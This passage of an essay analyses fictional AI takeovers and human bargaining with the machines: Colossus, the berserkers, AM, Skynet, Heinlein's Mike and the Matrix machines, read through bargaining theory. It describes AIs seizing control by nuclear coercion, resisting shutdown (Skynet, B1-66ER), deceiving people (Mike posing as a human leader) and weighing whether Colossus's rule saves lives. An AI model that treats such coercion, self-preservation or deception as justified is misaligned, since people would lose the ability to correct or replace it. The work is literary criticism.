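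Accounts also disagree about what happens to Guardian, the Soviet machine. According to the University of Southern California essay, Colossus destroys it soon after they exchange data. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the two as ruling together at the end "as a single entity", and in Jovial Jay's account Colossus announces that they are now one. Sci Fi Film Fiesta quotes Colossus as speaking with "the voice of unity", so the essay is almost certainly wrong. The merger matters to the defeated humans because two separate machines might have turned against each other, and people could then have offered to help one of them.

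Colossus also demands an island for a more advanced computer, which Forbin is to build. In the film it chooses Crete, and half a million people must leave. In the novel it chooses the Isle of Wight, which Jones gives a population of one and a half million.

People have good reason to resist this demand in particular. Colossus has so far relied on them to lay its cables, service its missiles and kill its enemies. If the new machine can do more of this work itself, people will have less leverage, much as the Finns would have had less once Stalin held the islands he asked for. Engineers who refused to build it would withhold something that Colossus wants and cannot quickly get elsewhere. They would also risk their cities, and neither the novel nor the film shows a general refusal.

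### Why people can obey Colossus

Pynadath sums up the machine's method in one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." The rule works because Colossus also leaves X alone if X gives it Y. It shoots down the missile heading for Texas once the line is restored, and it grants Forbin the private nights it has agreed to. After the sabotage, Forbin deserves death by its rules, but it offers to spare him if he obeys.

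In this way Colossus soon builds a record of keeping its word, which a machine new to power lacks. It has little reason to cheat, because it wants to end war and killing people who have stopped fighting would not help. If it punished the obedient along with the rebels, people would have nothing left to lose by rebelling. It also has no feelings. The President had boasted that it could never act in a fit of temper, and this makes it easier to obey, because people know what it will punish.

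The promises are narrow, however. Forbin warns early on that Colossus deals in the exact meaning of words, and "Obey me and live" does not protect everyone. The people of the Siberian town had not disobeyed Colossus, which had never given them an order. In the novel, some of Guardian's scientists die only because it has no further use for them. Colossus keeps its word to Forbin while it still needs him, so its record is weak evidence of how it will treat people once it needs nobody.

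Colossus has less reason to trust people than they have to trust it. The two governments pretended to follow its order about aiming the missiles while using the order as cover to fit dummy triggers. Colossus responds by watching everyone and punishing deceit in public, and its rule may always depend on both.

### Is pride all that people lose?

Colossus rules by threatening to use its missiles, but it also argues that its rule is justified. Most people live under rulers they did not choose, and before Colossus took over, two of those rulers had been preparing to kill millions. They had also lied to their citizens about the missile launches. Colossus says that freedom was always an illusion, so it has taken nothing real away. In return, it promises people safety from war, hunger and disease. It expects them to defend it eventually out of self-interest.

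The film's Colossus could have saved more lives than it took. If it killed 10,000 people and a nuclear war would have killed 100 million, it saved lives on average as long as the chance of war without it was greater than one in ten thousand. Few people in 1970 would have put the chance that low. In the novel, if three million people die in Los Angeles, the chance of war has to be above three in a hundred, which is still not obviously too high an estimate for the Cold War.

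Colossus is wrong about what people lose under its rule. People in Siberia lose their lives, the people of Crete lose their homes, and Forbin loses his privacy. If freedom were only an illusion, Colossus would have nothing to suppress and would not need cameras to watch him.

People also lose the ability to correct a mistake. Human rulers die, lose elections and face revolts, so a bad one does not last for ever. Colossus will judge its own performance. Like Williamson's humanoids, it means well, but nobody will be able to replace it if its idea of plenty turns out to be unbearable.

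Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to regard it with respect, awe and even love, and Forbin shouts "Never!" Jovial Jay takes this as a refusal to build the new machines, which would have deprived Colossus of something. Pynadath and Sci Fi Film Fiesta treat it as an answer to the prediction of love, and on their reading Colossus loses nothing by it. Colossus never ordered Forbin to love it. It can rule a man who hates it, and unlike the humanoids it does not try to change his mind by surgery.

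The film ends there, but Jones's novel adds another word, "Never?", which leaves readers to wonder whether Forbin is beginning to doubt himself. Speculiction (2026), a book blog, at first found the novel's ending abrupt and forced, but then decided that Jones had followed his idea to its logical conclusion when most such stories would have rescued the humans. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes the film's message to be the usual one, that people are better off free and foolish, even at the risk of a third world war. That reading seems too confident, because the film gives the machine a long speech in its own defence.

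### Overthrowing Colossus and wanting it back

Jones continued the story in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), which opens five years later, although he moves the date from the 1990s to the twenty-second century. Part of the prediction has come true. A religious movement called the Sect worships Colossus and reveres "Father Forbin" as its apostle. Hachette's page for the novel describes a world of constant surveillance in which Colossus has banned art. The Sect hunts traitors, while a secret group called the Fellowship works against the machine.

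Colossus still does not understand human emotion, and it kills people in experiments to learn more about it. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, describes an experiment that tests whether an artist would give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, which he does. Colossus can force people to do almost anything but remains unsure why they act as they do, which is a weakness in a ruler that relies on predicting them.

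Cleo, now Forbin's wife, leads the resistance with another colleague, Ted Blake, without telling Forbin. Martians offer help by radio, saying they fear Colossus will extend its rule to Mars. Forbin joins the plot after Colossus imprisons Cleo. Following the Martians' instructions, the rebels wipe the machine's memory. They learn only afterward that Colossus had expected trouble from Mars and was preparing for it. The Martians have already set out, and Earth can no longer defend itself.

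The rebels had overthrown Colossus without knowing everything it did for them. Colossus was partly to blame, because it had kept its preparations to itself. It had relied on fear and worship, whereas a government that explains its work can expect people to notice what they would lose without it.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) the Martians arrive as two huge black spheres, which turn out to be the moons Phobos and Deimos. They want half of Earth's oxygen to shield themselves from the radiation of an exploding star in the Crab Nebula. Forbin objects that a quarter of humanity would die, but the Martians are as unmoved as Colossus would have been. He lets them build a machine to collect the oxygen, and its first short trial causes havoc in part of England. Meanwhile he holds the world government together by bluff and works with Blake to bring Colossus back.

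Blake's group gets the machine running, with enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world if the Martians will not back down. This gives people leverage, because the Martians need Earth's air and could hardly collect it from a ruined planet. Colossus then decides to let the Martians have the oxygen. It has calculated that the dying Sun will one day swallow Earth but not Mars, and that humans will need somewhere to go. Forbin disagrees and attacks the collector with an old warship, destroying the collector but getting killed himself.

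Colossus and the Martians then agree that Mars will get its oxygen slowly enough for life on Earth to go on as before, and that Colossus will protect humanity until people have learned to protect themselves. Forbin's attack may well have helped, because it ended the faster scheme that Colossus had been ready to accept.

Forbin wants Colossus back because the Martians are worse, and he dies opposing its decision, so this outcome does not show that Colossus was right about love. The final settlement does improve on the terms of the first novel, because the guardianship is supposed to end, though Dellinger's account mentions no one besides Colossus who could decide when people are ready.

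*Jones, D F*, the author's entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, describes the first novel as the best of the three and says the sequels weaken its warning. A reader of *Colossus* can wonder whether anyone should ever have given a machine such power. The Martians in the later books do weaken that warning, because they make the machine's rule look almost prudent.

### A failure that people kept returning to

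Kirkus Reviews praised the first novel for its "precision and assurance" in January 1967, and Hachette quotes *Publishers Weekly* calling the book "top-level suspense".

The film's producer, Stanley Chase, wanted a little-known actor as Forbin, although the studio had considered Charlton Heston and Gregory Peck. He cast Hans Gudegast, who took the name Eric Braeden because a Universal executive told him that nobody with a German name could star in an American film. Control Data Corporation lent $4.8 million worth of computer equipment in return for having its name on the screen. Guards watched the equipment overnight, and the crew could not drink coffee near the computers.

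Universal opened the film in a single New York cinema in May 1970, without publicity, under the title *The Forbin Project*. It sold few tickets, and the studio withdrew it. Universal re-released it that summer with "Colossus" back in the title, but it took only $308,828 in the cinemas that *Variety* tracked, against a budget of about $2 million. Critics received it more favourably. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* enjoyed its humour and intelligence, while Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* thought the script literate but the ending weak. The film was nominated in 1971 for a Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. By 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* had ranked it second among the films of the decade, after *The Exorcist*.

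Universal and Imagine Entertainment later planned a remake. Ron Howard was to direct it, and Will Smith joined as the star in 2010. At least three screenwriters worked on the script, the last of them Ed Solomon in 2013, but the studio never made the film.

The original film has drawn new attention as computers have taken on more military work. Around its 55th anniversary, Hill, in *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic '70s Thriller*, compared it with the software that helps choose air strike targets and people to deport. He worries that such systems let the humans who carry out their suggestions blame the computer. The comparison fits the military police who shoot Fisher and Johnson better than it fits Colossus, which can destroy a city if its orders are ignored. Today's users can usually ignore the software without such retaliation.

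In 2026 the podcast The Next Reel opened a series on thinking machines with the film, in *If you obey me, you will survive*. Neither host had seen it, and one had never heard of it. They came away convinced that events since 1970 had proved it right about almost every issue it raises.

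## Machines that offer no terms, 1963 to 1991

People who obey Colossus may survive. Other writers of the 1960s imagined machines that want people dead or in pain, and so gain nothing from their obedience.

### The berserker's offer

The American writer Fred Saberhagen began a long series about such machines, called berserkers, with *Without a Thought* (1963), which the magazine *If* first published as "Fortress Ship". A berserker is an unmanned warship almost as wide as New Jersey. During an ancient war, aliens built the berserkers to destroy anything that lived, and the machines outlasted both sides. One berserker can turn a planet's surface into dust and steam in two days.

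People think the berserker's tactics depend partly on the random decay of atoms deep inside it, so no enemy can predict them. This randomness also makes it a poor partner in any agreement, because people can infer little from its past conduct about what it will do next. Colossus, by contrast, builds a record of keeping its word.

In the story, two small human ships stand between a berserker and defenceless colonies. The men need a third ship before they can attack, and it is hours away. The berserker radios one of the pilots, Del Murray, and proposes a simplified game of checkers. "If you play well enough," it tells him, "I will not kill you right away."

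The commander of the other ship guesses that the berserker is using the game to check, before it attacks, whether its beam is working on Murray. The beam stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning ahead. Murray agrees to play because a long game will use up the hours until help comes.

Murray has to keep playing after the beam has scrambled his mind, so he hands the game to Newton, a trained animal that can follow instructions but can't reason. He prepares a couple of hundred small boxes, each with a position shown on its lid and coloured beads inside that stand for the possible moves. Newton finds the box that matches the board, picks a bead without looking and makes that move. After a defeat, Newton throws away every bead he used in that game, so the bad moves gradually disappear and he begins to draw every time. Donald Michie, a British researcher, had taught a set of matchboxes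 to play noughts and crosses in much the same way in 1961. The berserker goes on testing an opponent that seems to be learning until the third ship arrives and the men destroy it.

Neither side believes in this bargain, but the berserker uses it to get information and Murray uses it to gain time. A thousand years earlier the berserker would have swept the ships aside, but it has taken a lot of damage since then and now talks because it is no longer sure of winning.

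### What goodlife get for their help

The website Dark Worlds Quarterly describes that first story as a minor puzzle and "Goodlife", published in December 1963, as the point where the series really gets going. Its title character is a man whom a berserker has kept alive. Across the series, "goodlife" is the machines' word for collaborators who help them kill everyone else.

The machine gains a good deal from human collaborators, who can go where a warship can't and explain how other humans think. In return it only has to postpone their deaths. That delay may be worth more to a collaborator than it sounds. If a berserker lets a man of forty live for another forty years, he has personally lost nothing he could have kept, though other people have died as a result.

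A human collaborator cannot make the berserkers keep their promise to spare him. They have reason to keep it while he is useful and while killing him would discourage other recruits, but both reasons disappear once there is nobody left to betray. A clever collaborator would therefore help the berserkers just enough to stay useful and hope that they never won.

Humanity as a whole can't bargain for safety, because the berserkers exist to destroy all life and no concession changes that. A planet might gain a few years by betraying its neighbours, but it would then have fewer allies when the berserkers came back. Fighting works better here than in most stories of this kind. In Saberhagen's *Berserker* (1967), a collection of the early stories, people fight the machines to a standstill. The berserkers defeat whole planets but never humanity as a whole. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers*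 suggests that the idea of the machines has had more force than any single story about them.

### AM and its five prisoners

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", published in *If* in March 1967, is set long after the machine's victory. Gorrister, one of the last five people alive, tells the history of the war in a passage quoted in LitCharts' study guide to the story. The Cold War became a third world war, which grew so complex that the Americans, Russians and Chinese each built a computer called AM to manage it. They kept adding parts until the machines had honeycombed the planet. One day AM "woke up", linked the three systems together, and used their plans for killing against everyone.

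AM first stood for Allied Mastercomputer and eventually for Aggressive Menace. The machine reads the name as the verb in "I think, therefore I am".

AM has tortured the five for 109 years. It stops them from dying, gives them food they can hardly swallow, and changes their bodies and minds as it likes. Benny, once a brilliant scientist, now looks like an ape. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes a speech in which AM says it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that the word "hate" engraved on every tiny part of them would not express a billionth of what it feels.

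Ted, the narrator, works out that AM hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it. It can't move about, it has no company, and killing nearly everyone in a rage did not set it free, so it takes revenge on the five people left alive.

Ted is an unreliable narrator. He insists that AM has never tampered with his mind, but he also accuses the other four of being against him, so AM probably has tampered with it. Ted is probably right about AM's motive, though, because Ellison explains it the same way in Nightdive Studios' *Interview with Harlan Ellison*, where he compares AM to an unloved child.

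Nothing the prisoners do can satisfy AM. Its apparent offers usually turn out to be part of the torture. Nimdok becomes convinced that there is canned food in ice caverns a hundred miles away. Ted suspects a trick, but the group is hungry enough to go. They find the cans but have nothing to open them with.

The five prisoners do have some leverage. AM can't bring the dead back to life, and without prisoners it would have nobody to hurt. They could in theory threaten to kill one another unless it treated them better. But as soon as AM heard the threat, it could take away their hands or their wits. They can therefore use this leverage only once, without warning, and only if AM hasn't thought of it first.

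Their chance comes in the ice cavern. Benny, maddened by hunger, starts to eat Gorrister's face, and Gorrister's screams bring spears of ice down from the roof. Ted picks one up and kills both men with it. Ellen understands what he is doing and kills Nimdok, and Ted then kills her. He hopes the look on her face was thanks, but he can't be sure.

Killing the others is the only thing Ted can still do of his own will. AM prevents him from killing himself, and it enjoys his resistance as much as his obedience, so neither resisting nor obeying would count as a refusal. AM may also have planted many of his thoughts, but its fury afterwards is the best evidence that it did not plant the idea of killing the others. Ellison told Nightdive Studios that the ending shows a spark of humanity that "will do the unspeakable in the name of kindness".

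AM prevents Ted from doing anything like it again by turning him into a soft, slow creature with no mouth and no way to harm itself. AM also stretches his sense of time. Centuries later, he takes comfort in knowing the other four are safe, though he thinks AM has won.

### The game that Ellison said nobody could win

When the publisher Cyberdreams asked the writer David Sears to help turn the story into a computer game, he could not see how. Other people in the industry loved Ellison's work but thought this story would never make a game, Sears recalls in Game Informer's *Classic GI I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream* (2016). He found an approach by asking Ellison why AM had saved these five people in particular, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* calls the game's central question.

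Cyberdreams released the game in 1995. Ellison co-wrote it and voiced AM. AM sends each prisoner through an ordeal built around that person's worst fear or guilt. Nimdok, for example, was a doctor in a Nazi concentration camp, and AM has used his research to keep the prisoners alive and reshape them. AM promises Gorrister that he can finally kill himself, then sabotages every method he tries. An on-screen gauge rises when a character behaves well, and a high reading improves the player's chances in the final contest.

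To win, the prisoners need help from the Russian and Chinese computers, which still exist as separate minds inside AM and secretly work against it. They help one prisoner enter AM's mind as a program. The player has to disable the three parts of AM's mind, which the designers modelled on Freud's id, ego and superego, and then shut down all three computers. In the best ending, 750 people frozen on the Moon wake up, and Earth becomes habitable again. The prisoner who won stays behind as a program in case the machines recover.

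One of the game's seven endings shows the danger of the alliance, because the Russian and Chinese computers need the prisoner only until AM falls. Once the prisoner makes AM harmless, they take its place. As a consolation, they let AM decide what happens to the last human, and AM turns that human into another creature with no mouth.

Before the release, Ellison promised a game that "you cannot possibly win". Sears says he talked Ellison out of having only bad endings. Yet in 2013 Ellison still said that players could get closer to success by acting nobly but could never beat the game. The best ending contradicts him, although none of the five prisoners gets an ordinary life back.

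### Skynet, a machine that is losing

The best-known line about a machine that refuses terms comes from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, tells a waitress named Sarah Connor that the cyborg hunting her "can't be bargained with". He says it feels no pity, remorse or fear and will not stop until she is dead.

Reese is describing one assassin, not Skynet, the defence computer that sent it. The Terminator has an order to kill Sarah and no authority to change it. In the longer version of *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), another Terminator explains that Skynet disables learning in the units it sends out alone. Like Schelling's unmanned vehicle, such a machine can't lose its nerve or decide the job isn't worth it. The Terminator's limits don't settle whether people could have made a deal with Skynet.

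According to Reese, the American military connected Skynet to everything and trusted it to run the country's defences. Skynet then became intelligent. It saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

The second film adds a provocation. When Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997, its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires American missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russians will fire back and kill its enemies in the United States. Three billion people die. Skynet needs the Russian missile crews to cooperate, and it gets their cooperation without offering them anything, because both countries had spent decades promising to retaliate in order to deter an attack.

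Fear explains this attack better than hatred does. The operators might have promised to leave Skynet running, but it had just seen them reach for the switch and could not know whether they would keep their word. People could hardly have trusted a promise from Skynet either. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and the two sides had only minutes to solve it. Skynet could still have tried deterrence by threatening to launch the missiles if anyone touched the switch, and the films never explain why it attacked instead.

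Extermination turns out to be a bad choice for Skynet. In the first film, its machines round up the survivors into camps. They keep some alive to load bodies into the disposal units, and Reese has a prisoner's code burned into his arm. Like a berserker's goodlife, these prisoners have their deaths delayed, but they haven't agreed to anything. Then John Connor, Sarah's future son, teaches them to storm the wire. People who expect to die have little reason to obey. An offer to spare anyone who stopped fighting might have divided them, even if many doubted it.

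By 2029 the humans have nearly won the war. Reese tells the police that his side has smashed Skynet's defence grid, and that killing Connor at that point would make no difference. Skynet therefore sends the Terminator back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before he is born.

In 2029, then, people can dictate terms, but a secret attack probably looks better to Skynet than asking for any. Kecskemeti's losers kept some bargaining power because the winner wanted to avoid a last battle. Skynet has something better, a working time machine that threatens everything the humans have won. But it would have trouble proving that the threat was real, because if it changed the past as a demonstration, perhaps nobody would remember that things had ever been different. It also has no reason to think that people would let it survive after what it has done.

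The characters in *Terminator 2* turn to Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, rather than try to negotiate with Skynet itself. Sarah reaches him first and shoots him in the shoulder, but she can't bring herself to kill him. Dyson is horrified when the others tell him what is coming, and he dies helping them destroy his research. He can be persuaded because he never wanted the result, and because Skynet does not exist yet.

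AI researchers have grown tired of seeing Terminators in news stories about their work. The first film is an odd illustration of an unbeatable machine, because its machines lose the war and an unarmed waitress crushes the Terminator in a factory press.

### A computer on the rebels' side

In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), which *If* also serialised, a computer helps one group of people force terms on another. The Moon is a former penal colony that ships grain to Earth under the control of an unpopular Authority. The Authority's main computer was built to run the catapult that launches the grain. Its owners kept giving it more jobs and memory, and eventually it became conscious. Manuel, the technician who looks after it, calls it Mike and teaches it about jokes.

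Mike calculates that the grain shipments will bring famine to the Moon within a decade. It puts a rebellion's chance of success at about one in seven, and joins mainly because its friends are taking part. The rebels cannot invade Earth, but the catapult can throw rocks as well as grain, and a large rock from the Moon hits with the force of a nuclear bomb.

The rebels use the rocks much as Schelling would have advised. They want Earth's governments to recognise their independence, a limited demand that those governments can meet. They choose mostly empty targets and announce the places and times beforehand, though some people go to watch and are killed. When Earth's forces attack the main catapult, the rebels continue the bombardment with a second, hidden one. They stop when the governments give way and recognise the new country.

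Few of the Moon's people know the risk they have taken. Mike has posed as Adam Selene, the human chairman of the revolution, and it controls the telephones and much of the machinery that keeps the colony alive. It could have ruled the Moon if it had wanted to. Heinlein avoids the problem by having Mike fall silent after Earth's bombing. The computer still works, but Mike no longer answers when Manuel calls, and Manuel mourns his friend.

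### Hatred, indifference and need

Mike and AM both start as computers that people keep adding parts to until they wake up, which nobody intends or notices right away. Mike finds a technician who likes talking to it, and it wants more human company. AM apparently finds no one like that. It wants people to suffer, so it needs them alive, but this gives them less to bargain with than if it needed their work.

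Fearon's arithmetic shows how hatred can rule out a settlement. The machine in the earlier example has a 0.95 chance of winning and loses 0.02 by fighting, so it would settle for 0.93 of the prize. If it also values hurting people at 0.10, fighting brings it a net gain of 0.08 beyond its expected winnings. It will then accept no less than 0.95 + 0.08 = 1.03, which is more than the whole prize, so it would keep fighting even if people offered everything.

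Indifference does not stop a machine from bargaining. Colossus feels nothing for people when it begins making demands, and it bargains constantly. A berserker feels nothing for them either, and it makes offers whenever a human can help it. It refuses a general peace because its purpose is to kill people, so it is not indifferent to them in the way that Hawking's engineer is indifferent to the ants. The engineer would presumably build the dam somewhere else if that were just as easy, whereas a berserker seeks people out to kill them.

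Hatred therefore explains AM's refusal better than indifference does, but it doesn't explain the berserkers or Skynet. The berserkers have orders to kill everyone, and Skynet expects people to switch it off. Skynet might have accepted a deal if someone had found a way to guarantee it.

Even AM may once have had a reason to bargain. If Ted is right that it hates people because it is trapped, human engineers might have helped by building it a body, or at least by keeping it company. But like Čapek's robots, AM killed the people who could have helped it. The five it saved can't build anything, and it no longer wants their help.

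## Surrender, occupation and truce on screen, 1999 to 2021

Unlike AM, the machines of the Matrix films ask for a settlement before they fight. When *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, begins, they have long since won. They draw power from the bodies of sleeping people, whose minds share a simulation of the late twentieth century called the Matrix. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated film that Mahiro Maeda directed for the collection *The Animatrix* (2003), explains how people lost the war.

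### Zero One asks to join the United Nations

In the middle of the twenty-first century, people build intelligent robots to do their work. In 2090 a household robot called B1-66ER learns that its owner means to scrap it, and kills him. It tells the court that it did not want to die. The court orders its destruction, and governments then try to destroy all the other robots. The survivors establish their own city in the desert and call it Zero One.

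Zero One's products are so good and so cheap that most of the world's industry moves there, and human currencies and stock markets collapse. Human governments respond with sanctions and a naval blockade, which The Matrix 101's *The Animatrix* describes as an attempt to starve the machines out. The machines send ambassadors to an emergency session of the United Nations with a plan for stable relations and a request for membership. The delegates refuse, and the guards attack the ambassadors.

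People have the most to bargain with at that session. They can open their markets, lift the blockade and recognise Zero One as a state, and they haven't yet used their nuclear weapons. But Zero One is growing faster than its neighbours, so any agreement would soon depend on Zero One's goodwill, which is the commitment problem again. Membership might have helped a little by giving the machines something to lose if they broke their word.

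In 2148 the human nations bomb Zero One with nuclear weapons. The heat and radiation do little harm to its inhabitants, who declare war and take one country after another. The governments may have been right that waiting would weaken them, but they badly overestimated their bombs.

The humans' next plan, Operation Dark Storm, covers the sky to cut the machines off from sunlight, their main source of energy. According to Collar, in *The Animatrix*, it also disables most of the humans' long-range weapons. Threatening to darken the sky might have given the humans some leverage, since the machines had a great deal to lose, but the threat would have been hard to believe because human crops also need the sun. Once the sky was dark, the humans could no longer offer to spare it in exchange for concessions.

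Dark Storm also gives the machines a use for the people they defeat. Human bodies replace the sun as a source of power, so people who might otherwise have faced extermination become worth keeping. The physics is poor. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, roughly the energy in the food that keeps them alive, and an engine running between body temperature and a room at 20°C could turn at most 5 or 6 per cent of that into electricity. The machines would get more energy by burning the food.

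### What the leaders signed

The remaining human leaders meet the machines' envoy at the United Nations building in New York. The envoy tells them, "Hand over your flesh and a new world awaits you. We demand it." It signs the document and then sets off a nuclear bomb inside itself, which kills the leaders and destroys the city.

Viewers disagree about what the document was. Collar calls it an armistice, which would only have stopped the fighting. According to the fan site Matrix Resolutions, it set out conditions, above all that people consent to live in the Matrix. One of the site's readers thinks it was an unconditional surrender, like Japan's in 1945, and that it also let the machines try human leaders for war crimes. In this reading, the bomb carried out the sentence. The theory is ingenious, but it would be strange to punish leaders with a bomb that also kills a city full of people.

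The envoy's demand is closest to a conditional surrender, because he promises something in return for the bodies. The machines keep the promise in a sense, but the leaders cannot find out what "a new world" means before they agree to it, and nobody who later lives there remembers making the bargain.

A winner usually wants a signed surrender because it makes the losing side's soldiers stop shooting. The surrenders Kecskemeti described worked this way, and they needed living leaders to give the orders. The machines kill the human leaders at once. Perhaps the orders have already gone out, and the killing prevents the leaders from revoking them. The ceremony also brings every surviving leader into one room, which would explain the bomb but not why the envoy signs first.

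Matrix Resolutions suggests that the machines wanted consent and thought leaders could give it for everyone, which would explain why the first versions of the Matrix gave their inhabitants no choice. The site also argues that the narrator of "The Second Renaissance" is a machine, since few humans would describe humanity as a species of strange mammals. It thinks the machines planted the film in human archives to persuade people that humanity had caused its own defeat. If so, a signed surrender would be useful to have in the archive. Neither idea has firm support in the film, but the second better explains why the machines' envoy signs a treaty seconds before killing the other party.

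### A prison that needs its prisoners to accept it

People in the Matrix have more leverage than they know. In the first film, Agent Smith, a program that hunts rebels there, tells a prisoner that nobody suffered in an early version, but people's minds would not accept it and "entire crops were lost" (transcript at Scraps from the Loft, *The Matrix (1999)*). A second version with more violence and misery also failed.

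The third version of the Matrix works because it lets people choose whether to accept it, even if they are only dimly aware of choosing. The Matrix 101 explains that more than 99 per cent accept it when given this choice. If enough sleepers rejected the program, the power supply would shut down even though they cannot go on strike, so the machines redesigned the whole world to prevent this. The redesign was a concession the sleepers had not asked for, and they have no way to ask for more.

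A few of those who reject the Matrix wake up and escape to Zion, an underground city that fights the machines.

### Cypher's private deal

Cypher, one of the rebels, wants to go back into the Matrix after nine years of living on a cold ship, eating the same paste every day and taking orders from his captain, Morpheus. He makes a deal with Smith over a simulated steak. Smith wants the access codes to Zion's main computer, and Cypher doesn't know them but can deliver Morpheus, who does. In return, the machines will put Cypher's body back into a power plant and his mind back into the Matrix. He wants to remember nothing and to be rich and important, "like an actor".

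Cypher lets the agents capture Morpheus, his leverage over them, before he has received his reward. He shoots two crewmates, killing one and wounding Tank, the ship's operator, and then kills two more by unplugging them. He is about to unplug Neo, the film's hero, when Tank gets up and kills him.

Nothing would have forced Smith to keep the bargain. Cypher had even asked to forget it, so he could never have complained about being cheated. Like a berserker's goodlife, he had to count on his new masters seeing some benefit in keeping him. They probably would have, because putting him back in the Matrix would have taken almost no effort and given them another body to draw power from, whereas a disappointed traitor at large might have caused trouble.

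In *The Matrix*, Cypher's argument for returning to the simulation is better than his conduct. Morpheus offers people a red pill that will wake them and a blue pill that will let them sleep, but he doesn't tell them what waking up will be like. Cypher says he would have refused if he had known. Someone recruited without the facts might fairly ask to go back. He could have asked for that without handing over his captain and killing his friends, although the machines would have had little reason to listen.

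The rebels in Zion worry about such deals. In "Program", another film in *The Animatrix*, during a training exercise a man tells a rebel called Cis that he has contacted the machines and wants her to return to the Matrix with him. She refuses and kills him, then wakes to learn that he was part of a simulation her own side had set up to test her loyalty.

### Two doors and twenty-three people

In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo learns from the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, that Zion is part of the design. Zion gives people who reject the Matrix somewhere to go and a war to fight. The machines have already let it grow and then destroyed it five times, and the Architect says that "we have become exceedingly efficient at it" (quoted on IMDb).

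Each cycle produces a person with unusual powers, whom the rebels call the One. Neo is the sixth. He carries code that the machines need to restart the Matrix before it breaks down, and the Architect shows him two doors. Fandom's *Architect* describes the terms. If Neo takes the first door, he returns the code, the Matrix restarts, and he may free seven men and sixteen women to found a new Zion. If he takes the second, he goes back into the Matrix, which will then crash and kill everyone connected to it. The machines are about to destroy the present Zion in either case, so the second choice would end humanity.

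Neo has a good deal of leverage against this ultimatum. When he points out that the machines need people for power, the Architect replies, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept." He may be exaggerating. In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), the machines go to war with one another after only some of the people in the Matrix have left it, and losing everybody at once would presumably have been much worse.

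Neo could have asked for more than twenty-three people, or demanded that the digging machines above Zion stop before he returned the code. He had little time to bargain, because the attack was already under way and Trinity, the woman he loved, was in danger elsewhere. The five before him had all accepted the terms. The Matrix 101 explains that each felt a deep attachment to humanity as a whole, which made the threat of extinction work. Neo cared most about Trinity and went through the other door to save her. This was reckless as a bargaining strategy, since he risked every human life for a chance of saving one, but it meant the machines could no longer rely on their prediction of him.

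The machines would very likely keep this promise if the One accepted, because they want a new Zion as much as he does. Without one, they would have nowhere to send the people who reject the Matrix. But they want the city only until it grows strong enough to threaten them. Its founders know nothing about the earlier Zions, so they cannot learn from what happened to them. Unlike Colossus, whose record people could examine, these machines keep their long record secret.

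### Peace in exchange for Smith

By *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Smith has escaped the machines' control and is copying himself over everyone in the Matrix, both humans and programs. Neo flies to the machines' city while their army breaks into Zion. He meets their leader, credited as Deus Ex Machina, which speaks through a huge face made of small flying machines. Neo warns the leader that Smith will soon threaten its city too, and that it cannot stop him without help.

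The machines' leader answers, "We don't need you! We need nothing!", as quoted on the fan site Matrix Wiki. It relents when Neo persuades it that he is right about Smith, and asks what he wants. He says, "Peace." The machines stop attacking Zion and connect him to the Matrix. After a long fight, Neo lets Smith take him over, and the machines send a surge of energy through Neo's body that destroys every copy of Smith. Neo seems to die too.

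Neo has leverage because he and the machines share an enemy whom neither can beat alone. That leverage disappears when he succeeds, and he dies at the same moment. TV Tropes points out that nothing then holds the machines' leader to its word. Zion could hardly have enforced the deal, because one of its own ships had just set off an electromagnetic pulse that disabled the city's defences along with the attacking machines.

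By pausing their attack, the machines give Neo, in advance, part of what he had asked for. They could easily resume it, but they withdraw. Matrix Wiki credits their leader with a sense of honour, and the films encourage this view. When the Oracle, a program that has long helped the rebels, asks the Architect for his word that people who want to leave the Matrix will go free, he asks whether she thinks he is human. The insult has some basis, given how human governments treated the ambassadors of Zero One.

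The machines may have kept the truce out of self-interest as well as honour. They gave up little at first by making peace with Zion, and it gave people who rejected the Matrix a way out without another war. The Oracle may also have been waiting for this opportunity. According to Fandom's account, she had helped to create the Smith who became a danger to both sides. If so, she arranged the leverage that Neo later used. The Architect tells her only that she has played a dangerous game.

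Neo asks for peace without saying what it should include. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix Revolutions, The*, Zion is spared and people in the Matrix are offered both pills. BreezeWiki's *Truce* has a longer list, drawn partly from a later game and partly from guesswork, under which the rebels may enter the Matrix to free people who want to leave while the agents keep order there. On screen, the people in the Matrix get their most important right, the right to leave, because the Oracle, a program, raises the matter in a conversation where no human is present.

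### What became of the truce

Two official sequels give different accounts of what happens next. In the game *The Matrix Online* (2005–2009), both sides have reason to prepare for the end of the truce. Zion expects it to run out and secretly builds a second city. When some of Cypher's admirers, who want to return to the Matrix, discover the city and broadcast its location, the machines go back to war.

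Lana Wachowski's *The Matrix Resurrections* takes place about sixty years after the truce and ignores that war. According to This Is Barry's *The Matrix Resurrections Explained*, the machines kept their promise to leave Zion alone and free people who wanted to leave the Matrix. So many left that the machines ran short of power and fought one another over what remained. Most of Zion perished in their war.

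The truce had no terms for this. The machines lose little power by releasing a few rebels, but the loss grows with each person who leaves, which makes the promise harder to keep. A better treaty might have limited how many people could leave each year, or required the two sides to find another source of energy before the shortage came. Neo had no time to draft one, and he could not have known how many people would choose to go.

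In *The Matrix Resurrections*, some of the machines sided with people during the machines' civil war and helped them build a new city, Io. Machines now serve in human crews and prefer to be called Synthients. WhatCulture considers this one of the film's most interesting ideas because it weakens the division between humans and machines.

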